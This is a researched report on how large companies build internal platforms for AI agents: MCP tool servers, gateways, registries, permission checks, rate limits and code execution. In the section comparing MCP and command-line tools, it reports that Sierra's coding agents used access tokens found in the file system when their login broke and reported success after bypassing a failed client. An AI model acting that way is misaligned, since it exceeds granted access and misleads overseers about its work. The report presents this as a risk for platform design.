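# Internal platforms for AI agents in large organisations: tool servers, access levels and governance

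## What an internal agent platform is and why companies build one

An internal agent platform is shared software that lets AI agents work with a large organisation's own systems, such as its code, ledgers, ticket queues and customer records. One central team runs the platform, and other teams connect their systems and agents to it instead of connecting each agent to each system by hand. Uber, DoorDash, Stripe, Cloudflare and Snap have described such platforms. All five use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from late 2024 for how agents discover and call tools.

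### The parts and how they fit together

An *agent* is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop and using the results to decide what to do next. The model only produces output. The *harness* is the ordinary software around it, which runs the loop, supplies context, offers tools, keeps state and applies limits. Claude Code and Cursor are harnesses popular with programmers, and companies offer other kinds to other staff. A *tool* is one operation the agent can call, such as "look up an invoice by its number", with a name, a description and defined inputs. When the model's output contains a tool request, the harness makes the call and returns the result to the model. Every action an agent takes on a company system therefore passes through software that the company's platform team can inspect and change.

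A tool usually reaches a system through an older interface. An *API* (application programming interface) is the set of requests a system accepts from other programs. A *command-line tool* (CLI) is a program that people run by typing commands, and an agent can use one too if its harness gives it a shell. A *tool server* is a program that offers tools over MCP, usually for one internal system or outside service. It translates each tool call into a form that the system or service accepts.

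The *gateway* is the single point through which agents' tool calls pass, and it checks identity, permission and limits. The *registry* lists the organisation's approved tool servers and agents, with their owners, versions and policies. The *platform team* builds and runs this infrastructure for the rest of the organisation.

An invented example, which later sections continue, shows how the parts work together. A finance analyst asks an agent to find out why the accounts system rejected a supplier's invoice, and to correct it. Her harness passes the request to the model along with a list of tools. The model outputs a call for the invoice record, and the harness sends it to the gateway, which checks it and forwards it to the tool server in front of the accounts system. The server returns a rejection code, which means that the invoice cites a purchase order that is no longer open. A second call,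 to the procurement system's tool server, shows that a buyer replaced the order last month with one under a new number. These two calls only read data, but the agent then makes a third that changes a financial record, by writing the new number on the invoice and resubmitting it.

### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released MCP on 25 November 2024. It did so because every new data source needed its own custom implementation, according to its announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). Addy Osmani's *MCP (Model Context Protocol)* compares the protocol to USB, which replaced the different cables for each printer and camera with one connector.

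The harness contains a separate *client* to connect to each tool server it uses. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a design in which a server receives only the context it needs, the full conversation stays with the harness, and no server can see into another. In the invoice example, the procurement server receives an order number but nothing of what the analyst typed.

The client sends `tools/list` to request a server's catalogue of tools. According to the Model Context Protocol's overview, each entry has a name, a title for people to read, a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema that formally defines the inputs. To use a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments, such as `get_invoice` and an invoice number. The server runs the operation and returns the result, which the harness adds to the model's context.

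A company about to base hundreds of servers on MCP has reason to care who can change the standard and how quickly. On 9 December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation that Anthropic co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. According to the Model Context Protocol's own announcement (2025), the foundation's board decides on budgets and membership, while the protocol's maintainers keep control of its technical direction.

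The maintainers name each version of the specification by its date. The current version is 2026-07-28, and the Model Context Protocol's roadmap (2026) schedules the next for 30 March 2027. Under older versions, a client first performed a handshake with the server and received a session identifier, which it attached to later calls. A company running several copies of a server had to send each client back to the copy that held its session or give all the copies shared storage. In *The 2026-07-28 Specification*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) announced that this version removes both the handshake and the session. Every request now carries its own protocol version and client details, so any copy of the server can handle it. If a task needs memory across calls, the server issues an explicit handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument.

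The same revision requires clients that connect over the network to put the message type and the tool's name in the request's HTTP headers, which are separate from its body. A gateway can therefore route or refuse a call without reading the body. The maintainers also adopted a rule to keep each feature in the specification for at least twelve months after deprecating it (Model Context Protocol change list, 2026). Many guides from before July 2026 still teach the handshake.

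The software developer Simon Willison recalls that interest in MCP was enormous through much of 2025, then faded once it became clear that an agent with a terminal could do most of the same things more flexibly. In *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, Willison (2026) says he returned to the protocol because a shell with internet access is risky, whereas MCP tools are "easier to audit and control". That argument matters more to a company than to a hobbyist, since a company has to answer for what its agents do.

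### Fifty connections or fifteen

Suppose a company has 5 agent applications and 10 internal systems, and wants every application to reach every system. Without a common protocol, somebody has to write a connection for each pair, or 5 × 10 = 50 connections. With a common protocol, each application needs a client and each system needs a server, or 5 + 10 = 15 components. Adding an eleventh system then requires one new server instead of five new connections. In general, for *m* applications and *n* systems, a common protocol replaces *m* × *n* connections with *m* + *n* components.

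The saving depends on size. A company with one agent application and ten systems needs 10 direct connections without the protocol and 11 components with it, so the protocol does not reduce the number of pieces to build. With two applications and two systems, the total is four either way. The product of applications and systems is also a maximum, because few agents need every system. Uber has more than 10,000 internal services, but the Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP* reports that Uber's teams had built hundreds of one-off integrations that nobody could reuse before the company centralised the work. That number was far below the theoretical maximum but still large enough to cause trouble.

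However, a company seldom has to write all fifteen components. ChatGPT, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot already include MCP clients, and some software vendors run servers for their own products. Most of the remaining work is writing servers for the systems the company built itself.

### What the protocol leaves to the company

A shared protocol standardises the form of the messages between agents and tool servers, and little else. Kodwani and Vlasov (2026), in *How DoorDash Built a Centralized Gateway for AI Agent-Tool Access*, list what the food-delivery company still had to settle once it had one: which agent may call a given tool and for which person or team, which credential the call should use, which tools the agent should see at all, and how to withdraw access or find out later what happened.

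All of these arise in the invoice example. MCP defines how the agent requests the change to the order number. The company's own rules determine whether this analyst may alter invoices, and whether the agent makes the change under her login or its own account. An auditor who opens the record six months later will want to know that software made the correction and who requested it.

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, ran into the credential problem in its first tests. One tool server worked on an engineer's own machine but failed once the team put it behind a central gateway, because the receiving service expected the engineer's identity but received the tool server's service account. In another test, an agent opened a proposed code change for an engineer, and the change appeared under the name of the agent's app. Snap's *MCP Gateway* attributes both failures to the loss of the person's identity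 somewhere along the chain of calls, which can happen even when the calls are well-formed MCP.

Permissions also have to be decided for every pairing of application and system. Five applications and ten systems may need only fifteen components, but they still require fifty decisions about access, and more if access depends on the person making the request. Before DoorDash had its gateway, each team tended to build its own login flow and its own storage for access tokens. Kodwani and Vlasov argue that without a central platform, every pairing of agent and tool ends up with separate code for authorisation, secrets, rate limits and logs. A shared gateway lets the company record its access decisions in one place and enforce them with one piece of software, although it doesn't reduce the number of decisions.

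The protocol's maintainers are working on part of this. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog lists a stable extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, that lets an organisation grant staff access to tool servers through its identity provider, the system that already handles their logins. Employees then don't have to authorise each application separately. But the extension grants access at the level of servers, and a single server may offer both a harmless lookup and a tool that deletes records. Agents that run unattended are another difficulty, because MCP authorisation "assumes a person with a browser at consent time", according to the November 2026 roadmap. The working group on agent identity was still forming, and for now companies have to solve these problems themselves.

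### Scale at four companies

Published counts give an idea of how much a platform may have to hold. Uber published its figures in an engineering post on 1 October 2026, and DoorDash's date from 30 July. The payments company Stripe describes its tool server, Toolshed, in *Minions*, an undated post that was online by April 2026. *The AI engineering stack we built internally* (Thakur, Roe-Meschke and Bhatia, April 2026) gives the figures for Cloudflare, which sells network and security services.

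| Company | Date | Tool servers | Tools | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | October 2026 | more than 800 | more than 5,000 | Uber |
| DoorDash | July 2026 | more than 200 | "thousands" | Kodwani and Vlasov |
| Stripe | by April 2026 | 1 | more than 400 | Stripe |
| Cloudflare | April 2026 | 13 | more than 182 | Thakur and colleagues |

The server column mostly reflects how each company divides its software. Stripe put over 400 tools on a single server, while Uber averages about six per server and Cloudflare fourteen. Tool counts are somewhat easier to compare, but they also depend on how the tools are created. Uber runs a program that scans its internal interfaces on a schedule and generates tool definitions, which are switched off when they enter the registry. A catalogue generated automatically will grow larger than one engineers write by hand, regardless of how many tools the agents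 use. None of the four numbers is a target, and a company can have an agent platform with fewer than two hundred tools, as Cloudflare does.

### Building, buying or leaving it to teams

The easiest way to start is to let each team connect its own agents, since the team knows its system and doesn't have to wait for anyone else. Uber's early integrations were built this way, and they convinced the company that agents with access to live business data were worth having. As the integrations grew, according to Uber's engineers, the company ended up with duplicated infrastructure and tools that were hard to find and tied to a single agent. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that speakers from Uber also said nobody could see which agents were calling what, or which data they reached.

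Snap's experience suggests that the strain can begin at around ten tool servers. Its first version ran on each employee's machine, with most servers in local containers (packaged programs that run in isolation) and some logins that expired about daily. This worked for a smaller set of servers, though staff less comfortable with a command line had trouble setting it up at all. The finance analyst with the rejected invoice would probably have the same trouble, so a company that wants agents outside its engineering department has a reason to centralise sooner than the arithmetic alone would justify.

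Buying is now easy, at least for the generic part. On 2 December 2026 the networking company ngrok added such a gateway to its product. A customer registers its tool servers, points its agents at one address, and chooses which tools each access key can call (ngrok, *One URL and one key for all your MCP servers*, 2026). A company whose rules are based on people and job roles still has to work out who holds which key, and keep that current as staff move. Open-source software is a middle course that avoids the licence fee, though somebody still has to run it. The vendor Solo.io, writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, says it donated a gateway and a registry, among other projects, to foundations under the Linux Foundation, and uses the gateway for its own internal agents.

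The companies that built their own platforms mostly cite something unusual about their systems. Uber's services communicate in three protocols, including TChannel, which Uber created, and its gateway translates between MCP and all three. An outside product would be unlikely to do that on its own. Stripe also built a harness, because its code runs to hundreds of millions of lines, mostly in an uncommon combination of Ruby and a type checker called Sorbet, and relies on in-house libraries unfamiliar to language models. Stripe did start from a copy of goose, Block's open-source coding agent, though. Cloudflare's case is weaker evidence for building, since nearly everything in its platform is a product it also sells, and its post ends by inviting readers to use those products. Its work on the platform took eleven months, beginning with a squad of engineers from across the company.

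Snap considered all of these routes, including turning its existing proxy into a central service, and settled on a mixture. It became a design partner of Docker, the container-software company, which built the core of the gateway. Snap's own engineers built the identity, credential and policy parts and fitted the gateway into the company's internal network. That division looks sensible for most large organisations, because routing a tool call is much the same everywhere, while the rules about who may change a supplier's invoice, and the login systems that enforce them, differ between companies. This judgement rests on a handful of cases, all reported by the companies that made the choice, and neither DoorDash nor Cloudflare says how much its system cost to build.

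Whichever route a company takes, a central platform can fail because teams bypass it. An engineer in a hurry can copy a password into an agent's settings and connect it directly, and the gateway won't record those calls. Kodwani and Vlasov treat this as a problem the design must account for. DoorDash lets teams register servers themselves, which Kodwani and Vlasov say takes minutes, reasoning that a ticket-based approval process would send people back to direct connections.

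## Exposing internal systems to agents: tool servers, command-line tools and APIs

Most internal systems already have an interface for other programs. The accounts system in the invoice example has an API that the company's payment software uses, and its administrators may also have a command-line tool. A team that wants an agent to use such a system therefore usually has an existing interface to start from. It has to decide which interface the agent will use, how much of it to expose, and what to tell the model so that it uses the interface correctly.

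### Three routes to the same system

With a tool server, the team writes a definition for each operation it wants to offer. The agent can look up an invoice because somebody defined `get_invoice`, but it can't delete a supplier through the server if nobody defined a tool for that.

With a command-line tool, the agent types commands in a shell, as an administrator would. If it doesn't know a command, it can usually run the tool with `--help` and read the instructions.

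In the third route, the model writes a short program that calls the API, and the harness runs it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a mistake can affect. One program can fetch forty invoices, compare them with their purchase orders and return only the two that don't match.

| | Tool server | Command-line tool | Code that calls an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context used | Every definition in every request, unless the harness loads them on demand | Very little in advance, but long output can fill the context | A short description or a search function; the program can filter results |
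| Model's familiarity | Comes mostly from the definition | High for public tools, low for in-house ones | High for the programming language, low for in-house APIs |
| Permissions | Per tool, and per input if the server checks inputs | Whatever the login allows | Whatever the credential allows, unless a proxy checks each request |
| Logs | Tool name and inputs of each call | Text of each command, if the harness records it | Text of the program; individual requests only if a proxy or the system records them |

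Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, attribute the difference in context use to where the knowledge of an operation is stored. A model retains nothing between requests, so the harness must resend the tool definitions each time. A command-line tool relies on what the model learned in training from decades of manuals and tutorials, which helps much more with git and other public programs than with an accounts tool that only one company has used.

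Tool servers are better than command-line tools at restricting an agent's permissions. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) compares the two approaches on fourteen dimensions and rates the command line better on setup, speed and cost, and MCP better on security and governance. Command-line tools grant their full capability by default, whereas a tool server exposes only the operations its developers declared.

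An agent can also use a shell to get around limits that the company set elsewhere. persistent.info's *Sierra MCP Gateway Dev Diary* describes how Sierra, which builds AI agents for other companies, had coding agents test the tools on its new internal gateway. When the login was broken, an agent would use a working access token it found in the file system or a local database. When the built-in client failed, agents sent the requests by hand and still reported success. Alier Forment and colleagues removed the credentials from the shell in their MCP tests so that an agent couldn't quietly switch to the command line. A list of permitted tools therefore limits an agent only if its shell can't reach the same system with a more powerful credential.

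### Designing a tool for the invoice

Suppose the accounts team writes a single tool, `run_query`, which runs any SQL query on the accounts database. The tool takes an afternoon to write and covers every question an analyst could ask. But the model has to work out which table holds the invoices and which column holds the order number, and a command that changes one invoice differs by only a few words from one that changes them all. The gateway receives the same tool name for a lookup and a deletion, so it can't allow one and refuse the other without interpreting the SQL.

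Now suppose the team writes `draft_invoice_correction`, which takes an invoice number, a new order number and a reason. The server checks that the accounts system rejected the invoice and that the new order is open and belongs to the same supplier. It then saves a draft for a person to approve. The tool can't change the amount or the supplier's bank details, because it has no inputs for them. The company can safely offer it to every analyst, and an auditor can understand the log entry without knowing SQL.

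Salatino and Broudoux (2026), in *The enterprise MCP scaling paradox*, make the same case by comparing a tool that returns one month's revenue with one that executes any SQL. They argue that companies build general APIs so that many programs can reuse them, while agents are most reliable with narrow, explicit tools. Even a good API often needs a translation layer, which takes most of the engineering work. But a narrow tool does only one job, so the accounts team will have to write another when an analyst asks about credit notes. A sensible compromise is a read-only query tool for a few approved tables, with narrow tools for all changes, because people's questions are much harder to list in advance than the changes they may make.

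Sometimes even an agent's read access should be narrow. When Sierra's staff wanted to analyse how customers used one of its features, Sierra built a tool that returns a summary, because the obvious alternative would have given any agent each customer's full content. The tool handles one customer at a time, and a separate model first rewrites the question to exclude requests for sensitive details. According to persistent.info, the calling agent never receives the raw data.

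A tool's wording matters too, because the model uses names and descriptions to choose which tool to call. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* contrasts `search_customer_orders`, whose description lists what it can search by and what it returns, with `query_db_orders`, described only as "Execute order query". A schema can require a date without specifying which of three formats the system expects. In Anthropic's internal tests, adding sample calls to the definitions raised accuracy on complex inputs from 72% to 90%. For the invoice tool, a single sample call would show whether an order number includes its prefix.

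### How four companies build their tool servers

Uber has more than 10,000 services, too many for a central team to write tools for by hand, so it generates the tools from interface definition files, which are machine-readable lists of each service's requests and their fields. According to *How Uber Runs 60K AI Agents*, a transcript of an April 2026 talk, a language model writes the tool descriptions from the names and comments in these files. Each service's owners choose which tools to expose and can edit the descriptions. Each edit becomes a proposed code change, which security software scans before it goes live. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Uber also blocks writes to critical services.

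Generated tools inherit the weaknesses of the files they are generated from. Salatino and Broudoux point out that a schema gives the shape of the data but not when a call is appropriate. A field with an obscure name and no comment is also likely to get a vague description. Somasundara and Tehrani (2026), who lead the work at Uber, describe "derived tools" in the abstract of their talk. Developers rewrite the descriptions of these tools for a particular workflow. Agent builders can also fix an input's value so that the model doesn't have to choose it. EnterpriseDB's *Building MCP Servers from Protobuf (Part4)* recommends generating tools for prototypes, then designing the production versions from scratch around what users want to do. That would be a lot of work for 10,000 services, but it is reasonable for the few dozen that agents use most.

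Stripe instead uses a single server, Toolshed, which had nearly 500 tools by the time of the company's second post about its coding agents. Any engineer can add a tool, which hundreds of agents can then discover at once. Stripe found that agents work best with a "smaller box", so each requests only the tools relevant to its task, and engineers can add themed groups of tools for their own agents. A single server is simple to find and run, but it doesn't separate a harmless document search from a sensitive customer lookup, so access rules have to be set for each tool.

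Pinterest considered using a single tool server but built several instead, according to ByteByteGo's *How Pinterest Built a Production MCP Ecosystem*, which draws on details the company has published. One server queries business data, another helps debug data-processing jobs, and a third searches documentation. Pinterest separated them so that each could have its own access rules and a short tool list that wouldn't crowd the model's context. Developers also attach a named policy to each tool within a server. For example, many teams can reach the data server, but only the advertising engineers can call its revenue tool. All servers use shared code that logs inputs, outputs and errors.

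Small servers need more upkeep because each needs its own deployment, monitoring and owner. Pinterest's teams complained early on about how much setup they had to do before they could write any useful code. The company responded with a shared deployment system that runs the servers, so teams write only the tools. ByteByteGo judges that the small-server plan would have failed without it.

At Cloudflare, an employee who wants to expose a system first gets approval from the AI governance team, then copies a template, writes the tool definitions and deploys the server. According to Cloudflare's *Scaling MCP adoption* (2026), the template denies writes by default, keeps an audit log and manages passwords and keys. If an author forgets to set permissions, the server is therefore read-only rather than open to writes. Cloudflare says setup takes minutes, though this presumably excludes the time needed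 for approval.

Stripe and Pinterest arrange their servers differently, but both keep each agent's tool list short and can control access at a finer level than the whole server. The practical advantage of separate servers is that each team owns its tools, so the team that runs the data-processing jobs can repair its own without touching anyone else's. Cloudflare's default for writes works with either arrangement and is probably the easiest of these ideas for another company to copy.

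### What a long tool list costs

Providers measure text in *tokens*, fragments of a few characters each, and a model's *context window* is the number of tokens it can process at once. When Cloudflare connected four of its internal servers to one address, an agent had access to 52 tools, whose definitions took up about 9,400 tokens, or about 180 per tool. This is a small part of a modern context window, but the harness sends the definitions with every request, so a task with twenty requests sends about 188,000 tokens of definitions. Providers charge less for repeated text that they have cached, so the cost rises more slowly than the number of tokens.

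Definitions also vary a lot in size. Anthropic gives an example of five servers with 58 tools, whose definitions take about 55,000 tokens, or about 950 per tool. Eleven tools for the messaging service Slack account for 21,000 of the 55,000. A catalogue of 5,000 tools would take 900,000 tokens at Cloudflare's average, and almost 5 million at the average in Anthropic's example, before the user had typed anything.

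Long lists can also make the model choose badly. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), the model was tested on *ToolBench*, a public collection of tools and tasks, and picked the right tool 92.4% of the time with 15 tools available and 78.2% with 640. With Alibaba Cloud's own tools, the definitions no longer fitted in the context window at 752 tools. *HumanMCP* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by about ten percentage points between 10 and 100 tools, using small models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) tested larger models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, and found only a slight decline as irrelevant tools were added. Similar tools can also lead to wrong choices. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy fell when a catalogue gained tools with related meanings.

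The effect probably shrinks as models improve. In Anthropic's tests, letting the model search the tool list instead of receiving it in full raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74%, and that of the later Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%, so the full list had hurt the newer model less. Both models date from 2025, and none of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026. The accuracy figures are therefore a reason for a company to test its own catalogue. The increase in token use is more certain, because a better model still has to receive the tool definitions.

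### Loading tools on demand

Tool search removes most of that cost while leaving the tools themselves unchanged. In Anthropic's version it works as follows:

1. The developer submits every tool definition but marks most of them as deferred.
2. The model starts with a search tool, which takes about 500 tokens, and perhaps three to five tools that it uses constantly.
3. When a task involves an invoice, the model searches for that word, and the system adds the few matching definitions to the context, typically about 3,000 tokens.
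4. The model calls the tool it needs in the ordinary way.

Anthropic says that with over 50 tools, this reduced the context used before work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Each call still includes the tool's name, so permission checks and logs work as before. However, the agent has to take an extra step, and it depends on good tool descriptions because it can't use a tool that its search doesn't find.

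Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, built a simpler form for a server with hundreds of tools. An agent starts with one tool, `find_tools`, and calls it with a category such as "operations". The server then notifies the client that its tool list has changed, and the client fetches the new list. When the agent moves to another category, the old tools disappear. The Agentic AI Foundation's *100 Tools Down to 3* notes that each search adds a delay, that somebody has to maintain the categories, and that not every client handles the notification correctly. The design also used the protocol's session identifier to track each agent's category. The July 2026 version of MCP removed sessions, so a company copying the design today would need another way to track the category.

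### Letting the agent write code

Code execution reduces token use further, because the tool definitions never have to enter the context in full. Cloudflare's version, Code Mode, replaced the 52 tools with two that together take about 600 tokens, 94% fewer than before. This total stays the same however many servers the company connects.

In the invoice example, the model would first call the search tool with a few lines of JavaScript that pick out tools with "invoice" or "order" in their names. Cloudflare's software runs those lines where the definitions are stored and returns only the matching names and inputs. The model then calls the execute tool with a program like this one:

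```
const inv = await accounts.get_invoice({ number: "48213" });
const next = await procurement.find_replacement({ order: inv.order });
await accounts.update_invoice({ number: "48213", order: next.number });
return "Resubmitted under order " + next.number;
```

The program looks up the invoice, finds the order that replaced the old one, writes the new number on the invoice and returns one sentence. The full records never reach the model. Cloudflare applied the same method to its public API, which has over 2,500 operations. Cloudflare's Carey writes in *Code Mode* that the API takes up 1.17 million tokens with one tool per operation and about 1,000 with two tools in total.

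Keeping results out of the context can save as many tokens as keeping tool definitions out. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes an agent that copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a sales system. With ordinary tool calls, the transcript passes through the model once when the agent reads it and again when the agent writes it, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. With code, the transcript goes directly from one system to the other. Anthropic's illustration shows a fall from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. Its measured average reduction on complex research tasks was smaller, from 43,588 tokens to 27,297 (37%), which is a safer figure for budgeting.

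Uber went through much the same sequence. It began with direct MCP calls, added one tool that finds and calls the others, and then moved expensive work to a command-line version and generated Python scripts. AI Engineer's *Agentic SDLC at Uber* (2026) reports savings of over 40% but notes that the speaker gave no baseline.

### What one "execute" call hides

The program above reads two records and changes one of them, but a gateway that inspects only the outer message logs a single call to `execute`, with code as its input. A rule that allows `get_invoice` and refuses `update_invoice` has nothing to match, and the request's header also gives the tool name only as `execute`. A manager approving the call would have to read a program, even though the decision is only about an order number on one invoice.

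The conversation transcript also becomes less complete. Intermediate results stay outside the context, so the transcript doesn't show which data the program read. If a longer program changed three invoices and failed on the fourth, the model might receive only an error message.

How much an administrator loses depends on where the inner calls go. In Anthropic's version, each call returns to the harness as an ordinary tool request, with its own name and inputs and a field marking that it came from code, so the harness can check and log it. Cloudflare's version for internal servers runs the program on the same portal that connects to those servers, so the portal could also check and log the calls. Cloudflare's server for its public API relies more on limiting the credential. According to Cloudflare's documentation, the generated code gets a function for making requests but never the credential,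 and the user chooses what the credential permits when connecting.

Cloudflare's sandbox has no file system and blocks outside connections by default, which makes it harder for a malicious program to leak data. But a sandbox doesn't prevent an authorised change to an invoice from being wrong. A company can instead let code call only the tools that read data, and have the model make a separate, direct call to any tool that writes it. In Anthropic's system, code can call only the tools that a developer has opted in. The agent would then find the replacement order with a program and call `draft_invoice_correction` directly, which would take the model one more step.

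### The dispute over MCP and command-line tools

Some programmers think most of this machinery is unnecessary. Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, wrote that he no longer used MCP with coding agents because command-line utilities did the same things more effectively. (He returned to the protocol the following year, as the previous section described.) Supporters of the command line often repeat the claim that MCP uses 35 times more tokens. Alier Forment and colleagues traced this figure to a benchmark whose creators attributed it to large catalogues and high numbers of calls, and found other estimates as low as about three times.

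They then ran their own test with seven harnesses and five models. Each agent had to find an issue in a private GitHub repository, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a directory. The researchers checked the repository instead of relying on the agent's report. In thirteen matched pairs, MCP cost between 0.43 and 29 times as much as the command line. The harness affected cost more consistently. Even when all seven harnesses used only the command line, five of them cost 5 to 28 times as much as the other two, which were minimal harnesses without MCP support. Runs failed about equally often with either interface, but 12.9% of the money spent on MCP runs produced no completed work, compared with 2.2% for the command line.

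The experiment can't establish which interface a company should use for an accounts system, because GitHub work is close to the best case for a command-line tool and most configurations ran only once. It does show that comparing the two interfaces in different harnesses mostly measures the harnesses. In one run, a configuration error made GitHub refuse every MCP call, yet the costs and logs looked like those of an ordinary, partly successful attempt. The only clue was in the agent's closing message. Until the researchers corrected the error, the share of wasted MCP spending was above 40%.

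In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) isolated the effect of the interface by giving six models the same operations through MCP-style calls and through typed commands, with the same software running both. Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with MCP and 56.7 with commands on simulated household tasks, but 64.4 with MCP and 59.5 with commands on simulated shopping. The better interface for this model depended on the task, so a general ranking may be of little use, although the models tested were mostly small and the tasks were far from office work.

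Inside a company, the case for MCP depends less on token use than on the drawbacks of command-line tools. Many employees use harnesses without a shell, and Carey argues that adding a shell opens a much broader attack surface than a sandbox for generated code. Command-line output is also free text, so a program that counts lines can miscount when an update adds a heading.

Sierra tried connecting its agents to GitHub through both a tool server and a command-line tool. GitHub's tool server was one of the first that the company connected to its gateway. Agents spent a long time searching through its hundreds of tools, and large responses filled the context. The models were already familiar with GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, and an agent could filter its output or save it to a file. But `gh` can change code as easily as read it, and Sierra wanted a user's intent and approval behind every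 write. Its internal agent system therefore creates a separate, read-only GitHub access token limited to specified repositories, which the agent uses whenever it runs `gh`.

This works because GitHub enforces the limit itself, whatever command the agent types. But output from `gh` bypasses Sierra's gateway, which tags tool responses by customer and blocks a session from combining sensitive data about two customers. Those checks wouldn't apply unless Sierra repeated them elsewhere. Sierra also didn't publish figures from before and after the change.

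Sierra's compromise suits a system that models can already use well and that can issue a narrow, read-only credential. An in-house accounts system whose only login is an administrator account with full access meets neither condition, so the company would do better to write the tool server for the invoice.

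## Routing tool calls through a gateway and a registry

Now that the accounts team has written `draft_invoice_correction`, the company has to control which agents can find the tool and which calls reach it. DoorDash's gateway splits this work between two programs. The *proxy* receives each request and allows, refuses or forwards it. The *registry* lists the approved agents and servers, and stores the information the proxy needs to handle requests: how to connect and log in to each server, which tools it offers and who may use them. Engineers often call the proxy the data plane and the registry the control plane.

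Uber divides its platform in the same way. The accounts team can therefore withdraw a faulty tool by changing one registry entry. The proxy will reject the next call to that tool, so nobody has to find and update the agents that use it.

### One call from request to record

The analyst's harness has a single address for all her finance tools. At the start of her session, it sends `tools/list` to that address, where the proxy identifies the caller. At DoorDash, every request resolves to a person, a service or an agent acting for a person, and the gateway carries that identity through all later steps. The proxy then fetches the tool lists from the accounts and procurement servers and removes any tools that the analyst's agent may not use. It also renames tools whose names clash, since both servers might offer one called `search`. The harness receives one short catalogue and passes it to the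 model.

A few steps later, the model outputs a call to `draft_invoice_correction`. The proxy handles it in this order:

1. It identifies the caller again.
2. It checks whether this analyst may call this tool through this agent. The next section covers the rules behind that decision.
3. It checks the call against the rate limits.
4. It adds a credential that the accounts system accepts. The agent never sees the credential.
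5. It forwards the call to the accounts tool server and returns the result to the harness.
6. It records who made the call, through which agent, and what happened.

A call that fails the second or third step never reaches the accounts system.

The fourth step can fail because the analyst hasn't connected her account, which she has to do once if a tool acts in an outside service under her own login. Kodwani and Vlasov treat this as a normal state. If the harness supports it, the gateway pauses the call, the harness prompts the analyst to connect, and the call then continues. Other harnesses receive a structured response with a link. A plain error would be riskier, because an agent may look for another way in, as Sierra's coding agents did.

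A gateway can also change a tool's result before it reaches the model. Uber's gateway removes personal information from tool outputs, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, and InfoQ's *Uber Builds MCP Gateway to Govern Access to 800+ Servers* (2026) also lists response filtering among the gateway's features. In the invoice example, the gateway could remove a self-employed supplier's home address from the record.

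### Bundles, filters and the two permission checks

The analyst's short catalogue comes from a *bundle*, a set of tools from several servers that the gateway offers at one address. DoorDash organises its bundles by kind of work. Its developer bundle includes selected tools for code, tickets, system logs, documentation and deployment. *Filters* determine which of a server's tools appear in a bundle and can vary by agent, user group or environment. Some outside servers offer hundreds of tools, including administrative and destructive ones, when a workflow needs only five.

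Cloudflare does something similar with "portals". In its example, one portal gives the finance group only the read-only tools for the company's code repository, while another gives engineers on company laptops the tools that change code. Both portals connect to the same server, so finance doesn't need a separate one.

Putting several servers behind one address takes little work, but it doesn't limit what each user can do with them. *Use agentgateway to Mediate MCP and LLM Traffic at Solo.io* (Sun, 2026) describes a short configuration file that combines servers this way and adds login checks and time limits without changing the servers themselves. Sun lists finer permissions for individual tools among the things Solo.io still wants to explore.

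DoorDash applies its policy both when the gateway lists tools and when an agent calls one. The second check is needed because an agent can call a tool that isn't on its list, for example if the model finds the tool's name in a document or in an attacker's message. Permissions can also change during a session. If an analyst moves to marketing at noon, her harness may still hold the morning's list. Aptible, a vendor, therefore has its gateway reject any call that the user's permissions don't cover, even though it already leaves those tools off the user's list.

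If the gateway checks permissions only when a tool is called, the model also receives definitions of tools it can't use. It calls them, is refused, and may spend several steps looking for an alternative. AWS's *Governing AI Assets at Scale with MCP Gateway and Registry* describes an open-source gateway that applies the same permissions to searches, lists and calls. A developer in finance who searches the gateway finds the ledger server and a forecasting agent but none of the human resources department's tools.

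WSO2, another vendor, argues for letting everyone see a tool that only some may call. In a regulated company, it says, staff may need to know that a tool for changing records exists, but each identity must get permission to use it. This approach suits a catalogue that people browse better than a list loaded into a model's context. A company can show staff the full list with a way to request access, and give each agent only the tools it can use now.

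### Separate gateways and trial limits

DoorDash runs its internal workflows and its external-facing agents through separate proxies, which share code libraries and registry concepts. Because the proxies are separate, an attacker who breaks into the internet-facing one would not automatically gain a route to the accounts system. The two groups also log in differently, and the separation lets DoorDash change one login method without risking the other.

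Rate limits protect the systems behind the gateway. Many internal systems were built for people, who look up a few invoices an hour. An agent stuck in a loop can request the same invoice hundreds of times in a few minutes. Scheduled agents can also generate more traffic than staff do. At Snap, people and the internal agent, Casper, made about 1.6 million tool calls through its gateway in the week ending 11 October 2026, and automated jobs make several million more each week. DoorDash can set a limit for a server, a tool, a bundle, a single user or a type of caller, which can keep a runaway job from using up the capacity an analyst needs.

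The right rate limit is hard to choose in advance. DoorDash can first run a new limit in *shadow mode*, in which the gateway records the calls it would have refused but lets them through. Suppose the accounts team thinks sixty calls a minute is generous. A trial at the end of the month might show that this limit would have stopped the agent that reconciles payments, and the team could raise it before anyone's work failed. The trial has to include busy periods to catch such cases.

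### Registering a new server

DoorDash lets teams add servers themselves, through a web page or an API. For the accounts server, the procedure would go as follows:

1. The accounts team registers the server.
2. The gateway sends `tools/list` to the server and stores the full catalogue.
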